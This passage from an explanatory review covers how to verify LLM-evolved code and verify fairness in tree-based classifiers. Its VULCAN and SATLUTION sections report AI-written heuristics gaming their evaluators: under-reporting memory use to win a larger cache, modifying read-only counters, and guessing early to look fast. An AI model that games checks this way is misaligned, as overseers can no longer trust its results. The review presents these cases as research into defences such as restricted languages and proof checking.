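Hui and colleagues believe this protocol is new. It assumes that messages arrive on time, that each computer sends the same message to all the others, and that a faulty computer stops instead of sending false information.

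The proof also depends on the number of crashes. Suppose four computers all propose committing, and two may crash. The third crashes in round 1, and its message reaches the first and fourth but not the second. The second moves to state B, then crashes in round 2 after its message has reached only the first. The first then aborts and the fourth commits, so the two remaining computers disagree. Hui and colleagues avoid this by adding a round for each extra crash and searching again.

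The exhaustive check likewise covers only a fixed number of computers. In this case, a short argument extends it to any number. With at most one crash, at least one of the two rounds has no crash. If round 1 has none, all computers enter round 2 in the same state. If round 2 has none, all the survivors receive the same states. The survivors therefore agree in both cases. The search does not produce this argument, so a person has to find it.

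The largest system tested had four computers and up to three crashes. The task was consensus, a related problem in which the computers must agree on a value, and all ten runs succeeded after an average of 56 hours. For atomic commit with three computers and two crashes, six of ten runs succeeded within the time limit. Hui and colleagues expect that the method might handle eight to ten computers for some protocols, but probably not 100.

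This is because the number of cases grows so quickly. Each crashing computer can stop in any round, after reaching any subset of the others. Including the starting proposals, there are about two million cases with four computers, three crashes and four rounds, and about 10³⁷ with ten computers, nine crashes and ten rounds. A solver could treat many cases together, but this growth, known as state explosion, affects all exhaustive checking. In Gordon's experiments, each additional agent would multiply the number of joint states by 45.

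### When the specification is wrong

Specifications can also come from a language model, which adds another source of error. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano, 2026) describes a system that turns goals, traffic law and physical safety principles into formal driving rules. A language model breaks a goal down into conditions, merges duplicates and translates the rest into logic. A checker is then supposed to confirm that each new rule has valid syntax, doesn't contradict existing rules and preserves the required safety properties. Only rules that pass should enter the system.

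The experiment covers only the first half of this process, for merging into heavy traffic and keeping a constant speed on a motorway. Rehan and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o mini both to write the conditions and to judge which were necessary and sufficient. They report no results from the checker and leave the use of solvers to find conflicts between rules for future work.

One of their translations shows why a consistency check would not be enough. The condition "sufficient distance from other vehicles to merge safely" became this formula:

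if traffic is not dense, then the distances in front and behind are safe

The original condition requires the driver to keep a safe distance. Under the formula, the distance counts as safe whenever traffic is light, even if the only other car is two metres away. In heavy traffic, the scenario at issue, the formula requires nothing. It may still have valid syntax and contradict no other rule. A solver that accepted it as fact could then prove that an unsafe merge is safe. Comparing the formula with a few concrete situations would reveal the mistake, as long as one of them had light traffic and a car close by.

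Omissions are just as serious when a specification guides a search. If Katz and Peled had required only that two processes never use the resource at the same time, a program that blocked both forever would have fully satisfied the specification, and the length penalty would have ranked it above a useful program.

### Rules that change after approval

A proof covers one version of the rules in one environment. Ma and colleagues point out that agents change even when their rules don't, because developers update the model, add tools and revise prompts. A rule that caught every dangerous command may miss dangerous commands from a new tool. Approved rules can therefore become unsafe without anyone editing them, as happened with the thermostat when its heater changed.

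Gordon's distinction between removing and adding behaviour suggests how to review edits such as AutoSpec's. A new or broader rule blocks more actions, so it can't make a forbidden action possible unless the agent responds to being blocked by trying something it would not otherwise have done. An exception or an extra condition allows actions that the old rules blocked, so it needs a fresh check. For example, someone could exploit the package-manager exception by disguising a harmful script as an installation.

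Part of this check could be exact. With 24 yes-or-no tests, there are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, combinations of answers. A computer could check them all and list every combination that the old rules blocked and the new ones allow. A reviewer would see the full effect of an edit in terms of the tests, including combinations that appear in no trace. This would not show whether the tests themselves detect dangerous commands, which would need to be checked again with every new tool.

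## Can code evolved by language models be trusted and verified?

AutoSpec's rules can only combine a short list of ready-made tests, but a language model evolving ordinary code can write loops, formulas and whole files. Companies already use programs evolved this way.

The best-known example is a short heuristic, or rule of thumb, that AlphaEvolve found for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the heuristic had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also lists "interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment" as benefits of the heuristic's human-readable code. These are plausible advantages over a neural network, but the announcement gives no measurements of them.

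A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of Google's infrastructure. The system had found rules for managing caches and improved how the Spanner database reorganizes its storage. It had also proposed a circuit that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next AI chips. Engineers need a reason other than readability to trust a counterintuitive design.

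### How readable are evolved heuristics?

A user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator that scores each candidate. FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, worked similarly but evolved only one function of up to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines, as Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*.

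The FunSearch paper, published in *Nature* in 2023, said that its programs "tend to be interpretable". Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, checked this claim by going through the code line by line. In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program has to put each into a bin before seeing the next, using as few bins as possible. A standard rule, BestFit, puts each item in the bin that will have the least room left.

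One FunSearch heuristic, c12, was evolved for items of 20 to 100 units and bins that hold 150. It has ten tests on the space an item would leave in a bin, and each test assigns a priority. Suppose an item of 60 arrives and two open bins have 75 and 100 units free. BestFit picks the first and leaves a gap of 15, which is too small for any later item because the smallest is 20. c12 gives the first bin a priority of 0.97 and the second 0.99, so it picks the second and leaves a usable gap of 40.

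Herrmann and Pallez found that c12 does little more than this:

1. If any bin would have at most 7 units left, use the fullest of these.
2. Otherwise, use the first bin that would have more than 21 units left.

An empty bin always meets the second condition, so c12 never leaves a gap between 7 and 21. Five of its ten tests therefore have no effect, like the useless conditions in other evolved rules. On 500 items, c12 used about 2 per cent fewer bins than BestFit. With fewer than 90 items it did worse, probably because too few items arrived to fill the gaps it left.

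Another heuristic, c14, has only four lines of working code but is much harder to understand. It first calculates a score for each bin:

(b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³

Here s is the size of the item, b is the free space in the bin, and c is the capacity of an empty bin. The next line reverses the sign of the score unless the item would fill the bin exactly. The program then subtracts from each bin's score the score of the previous bin in the list. A bin's place in the list doesn't affect how well the item fits, so it is unclear from the code why this should help.

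Herrmann and Pallez ran c14 on 50,000 items and compared each decision with WorstFit's, which picks the open bin with the most room. They concluded that c14 uses a perfectly fitting bin if there is one, and otherwise roughly follows WorstFit but opens a new bin if the gap left would be smaller than about 20. That threshold doesn't appear in the code, and the description still differs noticeably from what c14 does. They say they could have studied a black box the same way.

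Whether c14 counts as interpretable depends on the standard. Anyone with a calculator can work out its next decision. Herrmann and Pallez apply a more demanding standard, asking whether a reader could have predicted from the code that it would beat BestFit. An engineer responsible for a data centre needs something in between, such as being able to foresee what a heuristic will do under an unusual load, and c14 would probably fail that test too. Herrmann and Pallez were less negative in the slides of a talk three months earlier, *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics* (2025), where they called such heuristics interpretable, but "not that easily ?".

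They also wrote a simple rule with two adjustable thresholds, which they could tune in minutes on a laptop. It used 0.71 per cent fewer bins than c12 and 0.12 per cent fewer than c14. Because they chose the thresholds separately for each type of problem, the second margin is best treated as a tie. They acknowledge that knowing something better than BestFit existed may have helped them. Still, FunSearch needed millions of calls to a language model, and neither of its heuristics expressed the idea this simply.

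The evolved heuristics can also fail when conditions change. Herrmann and Pallez found that c14 performed so badly on one other distribution of item sizes that its results didn't fit on their graph. They cite a benchmarking study, *Beyond the Hype* (2025), which found that many such heuristics work well only on a narrow range of problems. Their own rule needs retuning for new distributions, but a reader can see which two numbers to change.

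### How a search exploits its evaluator

An evolutionary search keeps whatever scores well. If the evaluator has a loophole, a program that uses it can score as well as one that solves the problem, and may be easier to find. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many examples. In one, researchers used GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty programs, on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers. Their tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

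A formal proof against the same specification would not have helped, because an empty list is in order. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Such omissions are easy to make. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would guide the system to valid solutions.

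*VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027) looked for this problem in heuristics for caches. A cache keeps copies of data in fast storage, and when it is full, a heuristic picks what to remove. The researchers had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 write heuristics for a cache simulator and tested them on ten recorded workloads.

In the first run, the model wrote 50 heuristics, using the best earlier ones as examples. Each heuristic stores metadata about every cached object, such as how often it has been used, and reports how many bytes that metadata takes up. The simulator uses the reported figure to check whether another object fits. The researchers inspected the code and found heuristics that reported 16 bytes per object while using up to 40.

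Suppose a cache holds a million bytes and each object takes 84. If the simulator counts 16 bytes of metadata per object, it admits 10,000 objects. If the heuristic actually uses 40 bytes of metadata per object, those objects take up 1.24 million bytes, so the heuristic scores better partly because it has a larger cache than its competitors. The main text of the paper says that several heuristics had this fault, including the best one, while the appendix says that all 50 did. The appendix calls it reward hacking, but it could also have started as a mistake that the search then rewarded, for example if the model added metadata without updating the reported size.

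In the second run, the researchers used a coding agent that could explore the simulator's code and run its own tests. None of its ten heuristics under-reported metadata, but four changed internal counters that heuristics are only allowed to read. One contained a double-free bug, meaning it released the same piece of memory twice, which can crash a program or corrupt its data. The simulator has two ways of removing an object, and the tests never used the one with the bug, so the heuristic passed and ranked second.

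The size of the improvements is unclear. In the main text, the agent's best heuristic improved on a simple baseline by 0.2 to 23 per cent, while the appendix gives 36.4 to 46.8 per cent for the agent's heuristics. This uncertainty doesn't affect the faults, which the researchers found by reading the code.

### Vulcan and Anvil: limiting what the model can write

Dwivedula and colleagues first tried a very strict limit on the model's code. A standard rule picked eight objects, and the code could only choose which of them to remove. This prevented the faults but also nearly all of the improvement. With the best-performing standard rule, the gain over the baseline was at most 7.76 per cent, compared with 7.53 per cent for the rule alone.

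Their system, Vulcan, gives the model more freedom. The model writes a function that either calculates one number, such as a processor speed, or scores each candidate, such as how useful an object is to keep. The function is stateless, so it can't store anything between decisions. If it needs a moving average or a percentile, it gets this from a library written and reviewed by people. Developers also write the code that collects the data and carries out the decision.

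The model writes its function in Anvil, a small language based on C++. Anvil prevents three kinds of fault by leaving out the features that cause them:

| Left out of Anvil | Fault prevented |
|---|---|
| pointers and arrays | reading or changing the wrong memory |
| memory allocation and stored state | using more and more memory over time |
| recursion and unlimited loops | running forever |

A compiler rejects any function that uses a forbidden feature, so nobody has to prove these properties for each new heuristic. The faults in the cache experiment could not occur in an Anvil function, because it can't keep its own metadata, change the simulator's counters or release memory.

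These limits do little harm to performance. One task was to decide when a computing job should run on cheap machines that the provider can withdraw at any time. In 21,600 simulated cases, Vulcan's heuristic saved an average of $7.12 per job compared with a simple rule, while the best hand-written heuristic saved about $1.45. Vulcan's saving was 1.7 times that of an unrestricted search. When jobs could also move between regions, Vulcan saved about 7 per cent less than the unrestricted search.

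Results for caches were more mixed. Vulcan evolved a separate heuristic for each of 32 combinations of workload and cache settings. Its heuristics beat all nine existing methods in two combinations and came in the top three in 13. On one workload, 35.4 per cent of requests missed the cache with Vulcan's heuristic, compared with more than 72 per cent for two well-known methods. But the heuristics took an average of 13.4 times as long to run as the simple baseline. Anvil's guarantee that a function will finish does not ensure that it will run quickly.

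The guarantee also depends on the trusted code. If the library contains a memory error, an Anvil function that calls it can trigger the error. The three properties also don't cover every fault. For example, one printed heuristic divides by the time between an object's insertion and its last use, which could be zero for a new object. The printed version is simplified, so the full code may handle this case.

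Anvil does not check whether decisions are good or fair. If the loan list were written in Anvil, the compiler would accept it with R2, without R2, or with a rule that refuses everyone over 60, because all three versions use memory correctly and finish. The evaluator still determines which decisions the search favours, so any loophole in the scoring remains open.

### Checking every answer

For some programs, we can check each answer without understanding how the program found it. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve found a way to arrange 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central one without overlapping. Anyone can check this by calculating the distances between the 175,528 pairs of outer spheres. Georgiev and colleagues say that programs evolved to search for such objects are hard to interpret, but this matters little if the object itself can be checked.

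*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same principle to SAT solvers, the programs that many of the proofs and explanations in earlier sections rely on. Its system, SATLUTION, started from five solvers entered in a 2024 competition and used language models to rewrite them over 70 rounds. Each solver consists of many files, and the changes eventually added more than 10,000 lines, too many for anyone to review easily.

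A SAT solver gives one of two answers, and each can come with evidence:

- If the solver says that a formula has a solution, it gives the solution, and a checker substitutes the values into the formula.
- If it says that there is no solution, it gives a proof in a standard format, and a separate program checks every step.

New versions of the solver first had to compile and handle 115 easy formulas, then pass checks on their answers and proofs on a larger set of problems before receiving a score for speed. SATLUTION discarded eleven versions that crashed on some formulas and four that failed the checks. In an early trial of 20 rounds without fixed rules for the language models, seven rounds failed and eight produced much slower solvers. Some of the models' changes made a solver guess that a formula had a solution and stop early. Yu and colleagues withheld the competition's official score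 from the models until after round 33, to discourage tricks aimed at it.

SATLUTION's best evolved solver solved 347 problems from the 2025 competition, compared with 334 for that year's winner on the same hardware. SATLUTION used only the 2024 problems during evolution, so this is good evidence that the improvement carries over to new problems.

The tests don't prove that the solver is correct on every formula. But users don't need that guarantee if they check every answer, because a wrong answer would come with a false solution or an invalid proof, which the checker would reject. At worst, a faulty solver could then fail to give a usable answer. Checking makes each answer take longer.

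### Proving new code equal to old code

If a program is only supposed to become faster, the old version can serve as the specification. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, had AI agents rewrite functions and prove that the new version f′ always gives the same result as the original f:

for every input x: f(x) = f′(x)

For example, a slow function might add up the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, and a faster one might calculate n(n + 1)/2. Both give 0 when n is 0. If they agree for some n, they also agree for the next number, because adding n + 1 to n(n + 1)/2 gives (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, which is the formula's value for n + 1. They therefore agree for every n. Agents wrote proofs like this in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, and Lean's proof checker verified them.

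This closes the loophole that GenProg used. A sorting function that returns an empty list is fast, but nobody can prove it equivalent to a function that sorts. Ye and colleagues also check each proof in a fresh copy of the code, so that an agent can't weaken the original function or add a false assumption. They cite an audit that found errors in 39.5 per cent of the GPU programs accepted by one test-based optimization system.

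The agents produced faster versions of 156 of 189 small functions, with proofs. A few became thousands of times faster, but the median speed-up was only about 12 per cent. In one of the harder cases, the original function tried up to 2ⁿ combinations to find the longest rising sequence in a list of n numbers. The agent replaced this search with a table that takes about n² steps to fill, then had to prove how each entry related to the original search.

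Real applications were harder because few of them are written in Lean. Agents therefore translated 40 existing programs into Lean, and the translations reproduced 87.68 per cent of the behaviour tested. In 17 of the translated programs, agents replaced 92 functions with faster ones that they had proved equal. This sped up 47 of 51 typical uses, by an average of 12 per cent across all 51. But the optimized translations were still about seven times slower than the original programs.

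The proofs connect the optimized translation with the unoptimized one, so they don't cover the original program, just as a proof about a tree distilled from a neural network doesn't cover the network. They also assume that Lean's compiler preserves the meaning of the code.

Code that is proven equal to the original keeps the original's bugs and unfairness. If an agent sped up the loan list and proved the new version equal, the lender would know that it still refuses the 22-year-old with an income of 30, but not whether it should. Equality is the right requirement for Google's chip circuits. Google DeepMind says a circuit that AlphaEvolve had simplified needed to pass verification that it still worked correctly. Equality doesn't suit a new scheduling heuristic, which is useful only if it makes different decisions from the old one.

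| Program | Can a computer check each answer? | Must the new version match the old one? |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solver | yes | no, any correct solution will do |
| arithmetic circuit | yes, by repeating the calculation | yes |
| scheduling or cache heuristic | only basic requirements, such as whether a job fits | no |
| loan rules | only if the lender defines the right decision | only if the lender wants the same decisions |

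### What can be checked when the decisions are new

One way to check heuristics such as Borg's is to search for situations where they perform badly. During evolution, Microsoft's *Robusta* looks for inputs on which a heuristic falls far short of the best possible decision, works out why, and gives the explanation to the language model. Microsoft describes the resulting heuristics as "guaranteed to perform well in practice", but that claim is premature because Microsoft also lists measuring their remaining gap to the best solution as an unsolved problem.

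Another option is to prove particular properties, as with trees and rule lists. Short functions like Vulcan's are good candidates. One of them decides which pages (blocks of memory) to move into a computer's fastest memory. It uses two averages of how often a page has been used. The fast average gives 95 per cent of the weight to the latest count, and the slow average gives it 35 per cent. Unless the slow average is almost zero, the score is:

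fast × (1 + 0.55 × min(fast/slow, 2.5))

Suppose one page is used 100 times in every period. Both its averages are 100, so its score is 155. Another page has been idle but is used 100 times in the latest period. Its fast average is 95 and its slow average is 35, so its score is about 226. The newly active page therefore ranks above the one in steady use.

In tests on real hardware, the heuristic improved performance by 14.2 per cent on the benchmark used to evolve it and matched an existing method on the other workloads. But a workload with many brief bursts of activity might cause it to fill the fast memory with pages that are about to become idle again. This behaviour is easy to miss without trying some numbers, even though the formula is short and Anvil guarantees that it is safe to run. An SMT solver could probably find such cases automatically, but only if an engineer thought to check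 whether a newly active page can outrank one in steady use.

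## Can a classifier be proved to treat similar people alike?

A lender that promises to ignore age should give the same answer to two applicants who differ only in age. A program can check whether a small model meets this requirement for every possible pair of applicants. The requirement is an example of individual fairness, the principle that a classifier should treat people alike if they are similar in the ways that matter for the task. The result depends heavily on what the lender means by "similar".

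### Defining similar people

The narrowest definition counts two people as similar only if they agree on everything except the sensitive attributes. A classifier f is fair to a person x if this holds for every z that differs from x only in sensitive features:

f(z) = f(x)

Researchers call a violation of this definition "causal discrimination." The definition concerns only the model's inputs, so a lender can satisfy it by removing age from them and keeping another feature that is strongly correlated with age.

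It also ignores near matches, such as a 24-year-old with an income of 30 and a 25-year-old with an income of 30.1. A broader definition allows a tolerance εᵢ on each of the other features:

if |xᵢ − zᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every non-sensitive feature i, and x and z differ in a sensitive feature, then f(x) = f(z)

Taken strictly, this requirement rules out almost every useful model. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an income below 20, approves everyone else and never looks at age. If incomes within 1 of each other count as similar, a 30-year-old earning 19.5 and a 31-year-old earning 20.5 are similar but get different decisions, so the model fails a test of age fairness. Moving the threshold doesn't help. If applicants had incomes of 10, 11, 12 and so on up to 50, with ages alternating between 30 and 31, each would be similar to the next. They would all have to get the same decision, so the lender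 couldn't use income at all.

Athavale, Bartocci, Christakis and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024). A pair counts as a violation only if the model's confidence in the first person's decision is above a threshold κ. For boosted trees, the total t of the trees' outputs gives a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and the confidence is p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. A total of 0 means a confidence of 0.5, and a total of 2 means 0.88. An ensemble of many trees often moves from refusing to granting through a zone of low confidence, so most pairs on either side of the boundary no longer count as violations. The threshold doesn't help with the loan list, which gives only decisions and no confidence.

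### When does age decide the loan?

As the earlier table of age-sensitive cells showed, age cannot affect the loan list's decision if income is 40 or more, or if income is below 20 and debt is above 5. In all other cases, age determines the decision.

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers*, derive conditions of this kind automatically for tree ensembles. On the loan list, their algorithm would work like this:

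1. Find boxes that together contain every applicant whose decision could change with age. Here one box holds incomes from 20 to below 40 with any debt, and the other holds incomes below 20 with debts of 5 or less.
2. For each box, list the single conditions that put an applicant outside it. These are "income below 20" and "income 40 or more" for the first box, and "income 20 or more" and "debt above 5" for the second.
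3. Accept any condition that avoids both boxes. Only "income 40 or more" does.
4. Combine the remaining conditions in pairs and check again. "Income below 20 and debt above 5" avoids both boxes, so the algorithm accepts it. "Income 20 or more and debt above 5" still overlaps the first box.
5. Continue with longer combinations until none are left or time runs out.

The algorithm is sound because the boxes contain everyone whom a change of age could affect, and every accepted condition avoids all the boxes. It is complete in a more limited sense. If it runs to the end, the conditions cover everything outside the boxes, but the boxes may be too large because the program that Calzavara and colleagues use for the first step gives up some exactness for speed. An applicant inside a box may therefore be safe from discrimination even though the algorithm won't prove it.

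Knowing the conditions under which a model is fair is more useful than a single verdict on the whole model. An earlier solver-based method checked only whether a sensitive feature ever affects any decision, and Calzavara and colleagues report that 2 of 40 models passed. The loan list would also fail, although age does not affect its decisions for anyone with an income of 40 or more.

The experiments used random forests of 5 to 13 trees to predict income from census data, credit risk from German bank records, and ten-year mortality from insurance records, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Stopping the algorithm after six rounds limited each condition to six parts. In 16 of the 18 forests, the conditions still covered everything outside the boxes. The table shows the largest forests, with 13 trees of depth 6.

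| Task | Accuracy | Test cases without a proof | Random inputs without a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84.0% | 0.6% | 23.5% |
| German credit | 73.0% | 41.5% | 57.1% |
| Mortality | 81.0% | 2.0% | 25.9% |

The income and mortality results are good, since nearly everyone in the test data gets a guarantee. The German forest does poorly on both accuracy and guarantees. It is only three points more accurate than approving everyone, which would be right about 70 per cent of the time, and it leaves two applicants in five without a guarantee. Calzavara and colleagues report that deriving the conditions for these forests took between 13 seconds and about 30 minutes, excluding the time to find the boxes. Running times grew exponentially with the size of the forest.

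Ten conditions covered around 90 per cent of the provable test cases for income and mortality. The top condition for German credit guarantees that sex makes no difference for applicants who have no checking account, have known savings and have no other instalment plans. All five printed conditions require the applicant to have no checking account, so they give no information about applicants who have one.

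These conditions are also easy to over-interpret. For applicants who meet the top condition, the proof shows only that changing their sex leaves the decision unchanged. It doesn't show which features determine the decision, so it doesn't establish Calzavara and colleagues' suggestion that a person's savings are enough to assign the credit risk. It also doesn't show whether these applicants are rated good or bad risks. In the loan list, one of the two guarantees is that similar applicants are all refused.

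### Checking and training for one person at a time

A weaker but faster approach is to check only the people in a data set. Ranzato, Urban and Zanella (2021), in *Fairness-Aware Training of Decision Trees by Abstract Interpretation*, take one person, build the set of everyone similar to that person, and run the model on the whole set at once. They do this with abstract interpretation, which runs a program on a set that contains all the inputs of interest and possibly some others. If every leaf that this larger set reaches gives the same decision, the model is fair to that person.

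Suppose the lender treats incomes within 2 of each other as similar, whatever the applicants' ages. For a 30-year-old with an income of 45 and no debt, the enclosure contains incomes from 43 to 47 and all ages. It reaches only leaves that grant the loan, which proves that the tree treats this applicant fairly. For a 30-year-old with an income of 35, the enclosure also reaches the leaf that refuses younger applicants, so the check fails. With interval tests and similarity limits on individual features, the enclosure is an exact box and a single tree produces no false alarms.

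Ranzato and colleagues then put this verifier inside an evolutionary algorithm called FATT. It keeps a population of 32 trees, replaces branches of one tree with branches of another, and mutates trees by splitting a leaf or pruning a branch. The fitness function is:

0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × fairness

The table lists results for random forests first, then for FATT's trees. Fairness here is the share of training cases for which the verifier proves that all similar people get the same decision. Two people count as similar if they differ slightly in certain numerical features, or differ only in features such as sex or race. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positive cases and on negative cases, so a model that gives everyone the same answer scores 50 per cent.

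| Task | Accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Test cases proved fair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 82.8, 80.8 | 70.3, 61.9 | 77.5, 95.2 |
| Reoffending | 66.6, 64.1 | 66.2, 63.8 | 30.9, 86.0 |
| Local crime rates | 81.0, 79.5 | 81.0, 79.4 | 32.1, 75.2 |
| German credit | 76.5, 72.0 | 63.6, 52.5 | 90.0, 99.5 |
| Mortality | 85.3, 77.9 | 83.3, 73.6 | 2.9, 97.0 |

Ranzato and colleagues report that their method lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. That understates the loss, because balanced accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average. A model that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair by this definition, and the German credit tree comes close to this. It has two leaves and is 72 per cent accurate, while approving everyone would be 71 per cent accurate. The crime and reoffending trees are much better evidence for the method, because their fairness rose by over 40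 points while their balanced accuracy fell by less than 3.

Part of the gain comes from using small trees. Ordinary greedy trees averaged 572 leaves, and the verifier proved them fair on 52 per cent of test cases. When Ranzato and colleagues gave the greedy learner the depth and leaf-size limits of FATT's trees, that share rose to 70 per cent and accuracy fell by only a point. FATT reached 91 per cent with the same average size of 43 leaves. A lender could therefore get nearly half of the improvement by limiting tree size in an ordinary learner, although the limit made no difference on the reoffending data.

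Like the earlier robustness checks, these proofs don't extend to new applicants. But checking one person with FATT's trees takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the lender could check every applicant before sending a decision.

### BoxQTE: how much of the input space is unfair?

Zhao and colleagues use the tool BoxQTE to measure unfairness across all possible inputs. They illustrate it with three boosted trees that decide loans from income (0 to 1,000), race (coded 0 to 4) and age (0 to 100). The trees have 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations of paths, of which 12 are possible. The table gives the total for each of these 12 combinations, or boxes, and a positive total means the loan is granted.

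| Income | Race code | Under 50 | 50 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 300 | 0 or 1 | 1.25 | −0.77 |
| 300 to below 600 | 0 or 1 | 2.27 | 0.25 |
| below 600 | 2 | 1.40 | −0.62 |
| below 600 | 3 or 4 | 2.32 | 0.30 |
| 600 or more | 0 or 1 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| 600 or more | 2, 3 or 4 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

Race can decide the outcome for anyone aged 50 or over with an income below 600. In this group, the model approves only applicants with race codes 3 and 4 if their income is below 300. From 300 up to 600, it rejects only those with code 2. The group covers 60 per cent of the income range and 51 of the 101 ages, so the model is unfair on about 30 per cent of inputs.

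For larger ensembles, BoxQTE finds such regions with an SMT solver:

1. Write a formula with two copies of the trees, one for each person. For every path, it states that if a person's features lie in the path's box, the tree outputs the value of that leaf and records the number of the path.
2. Require the two people to differ in race, to agree on the other features within the tolerance, and to have totals with opposite signs. If there is a confidence threshold, also require the first total to be far enough from zero.
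3. When the solver finds two such people, use the path numbers to look up their boxes. Widen the second box by the tolerance on each non-sensitive feature, and keep the part of the first box that overlaps it.
4. Exclude this pair of boxes and call the solver again, until no pairs are left.

For example, the solver might pair two 60-year-olds who each have an income of 200, the first with race code 3 and the second with race code 0. The boxes overlap for incomes below 300, so this pair reveals unfairness in half of the first box. Pairing the first person with someone whose code is 2 reveals it in the whole box. If the solver finds that pair first, BoxQTE can skip the other one.

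The number of pairs can be enormous, so BoxQTE also gives limits that hold whenever it stops. Without a confidence threshold, they are:

(checked − unfair) / total ≤ fair share ≤ (total − unfair) / total

If BoxQTE has checked boxes holding 60 per cent of the inputs, and has found 10 per cent of all inputs to be unfair, then between 50 and 90 per cent are fair. It checks large boxes first because they narrow this range fastest.

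A confidence threshold can hide unfairness in this calculation. With no tolerance and a threshold of 0.8, the example model counts as perfectly fair, because a confidence above 0.8 requires a total more than 1.39 away from zero, and nobody aged 50 or over has one. Race still decides whether applicants in that age group get loans. Zhao and colleagues defend the threshold by arguing that organisations often leave low-confidence outputs out of their decisions. The guarantee is only meaningful for a lender that does so, for instance by passing these cases to a person.

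Zhao and colleagues tested BoxQTE on ensembles of 50 trees of depth 3, trained on five data sets. BoxQTE found the exact share in all 25 tests, taking 131 seconds on average. They compared it with a method they adapted from neural networks, which keeps splitting any region in which it finds a violation. The best of that method's three versions finished nine of the ten tests without a tolerance within the ten-minute limit, three of them faster than BoxQTE. The method never finished a test with a tolerance, so BoxQTE's clear advantage is in those tests. BoxQTE needed over nine minutes for some tests on law-school data, and its running time rises steeply with the size of the ensemble.

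### Proof compared with testing

Fairness testing looks for violations by generating hypothetical people, changing their sensitive attributes and comparing the decisions. It can't cover every possible person. The data sets in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) allow from about 9 million to 4 × 10¹⁵ possible inputs. Testing every input for the largest would take about 130 years at a million tests per second.

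Zhao and colleagues gave four testing tools an hour for each of ten combinations of data set and sensitive attribute. BoxQTE took 50 seconds on average and produced 12 times as many unfair cases as the best of the four. In three of the ten combinations, all four tools found no unfair cases, and BoxQTE proved that there were none. On one of the law-school models, two of the tools also found none in an hour, but about 0.09 per cent of inputs were unfair. Someone with only those two tools' results could not tell this model from one with no unfair cases.

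BoxQTE has one advantage in this comparison because it uses the structure of the trees, while the testing tools use only the decisions. An outsider examining a proprietary score such as COMPAS has to rely on testing. Testing also works on models that are far too large to verify, and anyone can confirm a violation by running the model on the two people's data.

Some verifiers report violations that don't exist. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) compares a new verifier for neural networks with Athavale and colleagues' verifier. Whenever the new tool proved a network safe and the older one reported a counterexample, a manual check showed that the counterexample was false. The older tool made these errors because it approximates the network too coarsely. BoxQTE doesn't have this problem, since a tree ensemble's output is constant within each box.

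The two approaches can also work together. Calzavara and colleagues suggest directing tests to the inputs that their conditions don't cover, because any violation must be among them.

### Who decides which people are similar?

The verifiers do not test the definition of similarity they are given, and some of the definitions in these experiments are questionable. Ranzato and colleagues adopted theirs from earlier work on neural networks. For the mortality data, they required that neither sex nor age group affect the prediction. A regulator might reasonably require this of an insurer's prices, but a doctor estimating a patient's chance of surviving ten years would be wrong to ignore age. The random forest was provably fair by this standard on only 8 per cent of test cases, perhaps simply because it had learned that older people are more likely to die.

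The law partly determines which people count as similar. *Latent Imitator* (2023), which describes a fairness testing method, takes its protected attributes from laws such as the EU's data protection regulation and UK equality law. But a list of protected attributes doesn't determine how close two people's incomes must be, or when age is a legitimate reason for a different decision.

Writing down the definition of similarity at least lets people argue about it. A broad definition also has a practical advantage, because a proof that covers it covers every narrower one. If a lender proves that its model treats people alike whenever their incomes are within 2 units of each other, a regulator who considers only incomes within 1 unit to be similar needs no new proof, but one who prefers 3 units does.

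### Violations that involve impossible people

Changing one feature can produce a person who couldn't exist, such as a woman whose relationship status is "husband". *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey, notes that test generators don't guarantee realistic inputs, and *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) lists false alarms as a consequence.

Some of these people are artifacts of how software stores data. Ranzato and colleagues give an example in which one feature records whether a person is white and another whether the person is black, each as 0 or 1. One tree tests the first feature and a second tree tests the other. The trees give the same result for every real person but different results for an input with 0 for both, so a simple verifier would report that the forest is unfair to white people. Ranzato and colleagues solve this by requiring exactly one of the features to be 1.

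Ruling out other combinations takes knowledge of the world. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) suggests adding constraints, for example that nobody below a certain age is married. *Latent Imitator* is instead designed to generate people who are likely to occur in the population. Naik and colleagues mention a solver-based method that searches tree ensembles for violations close to the real data.

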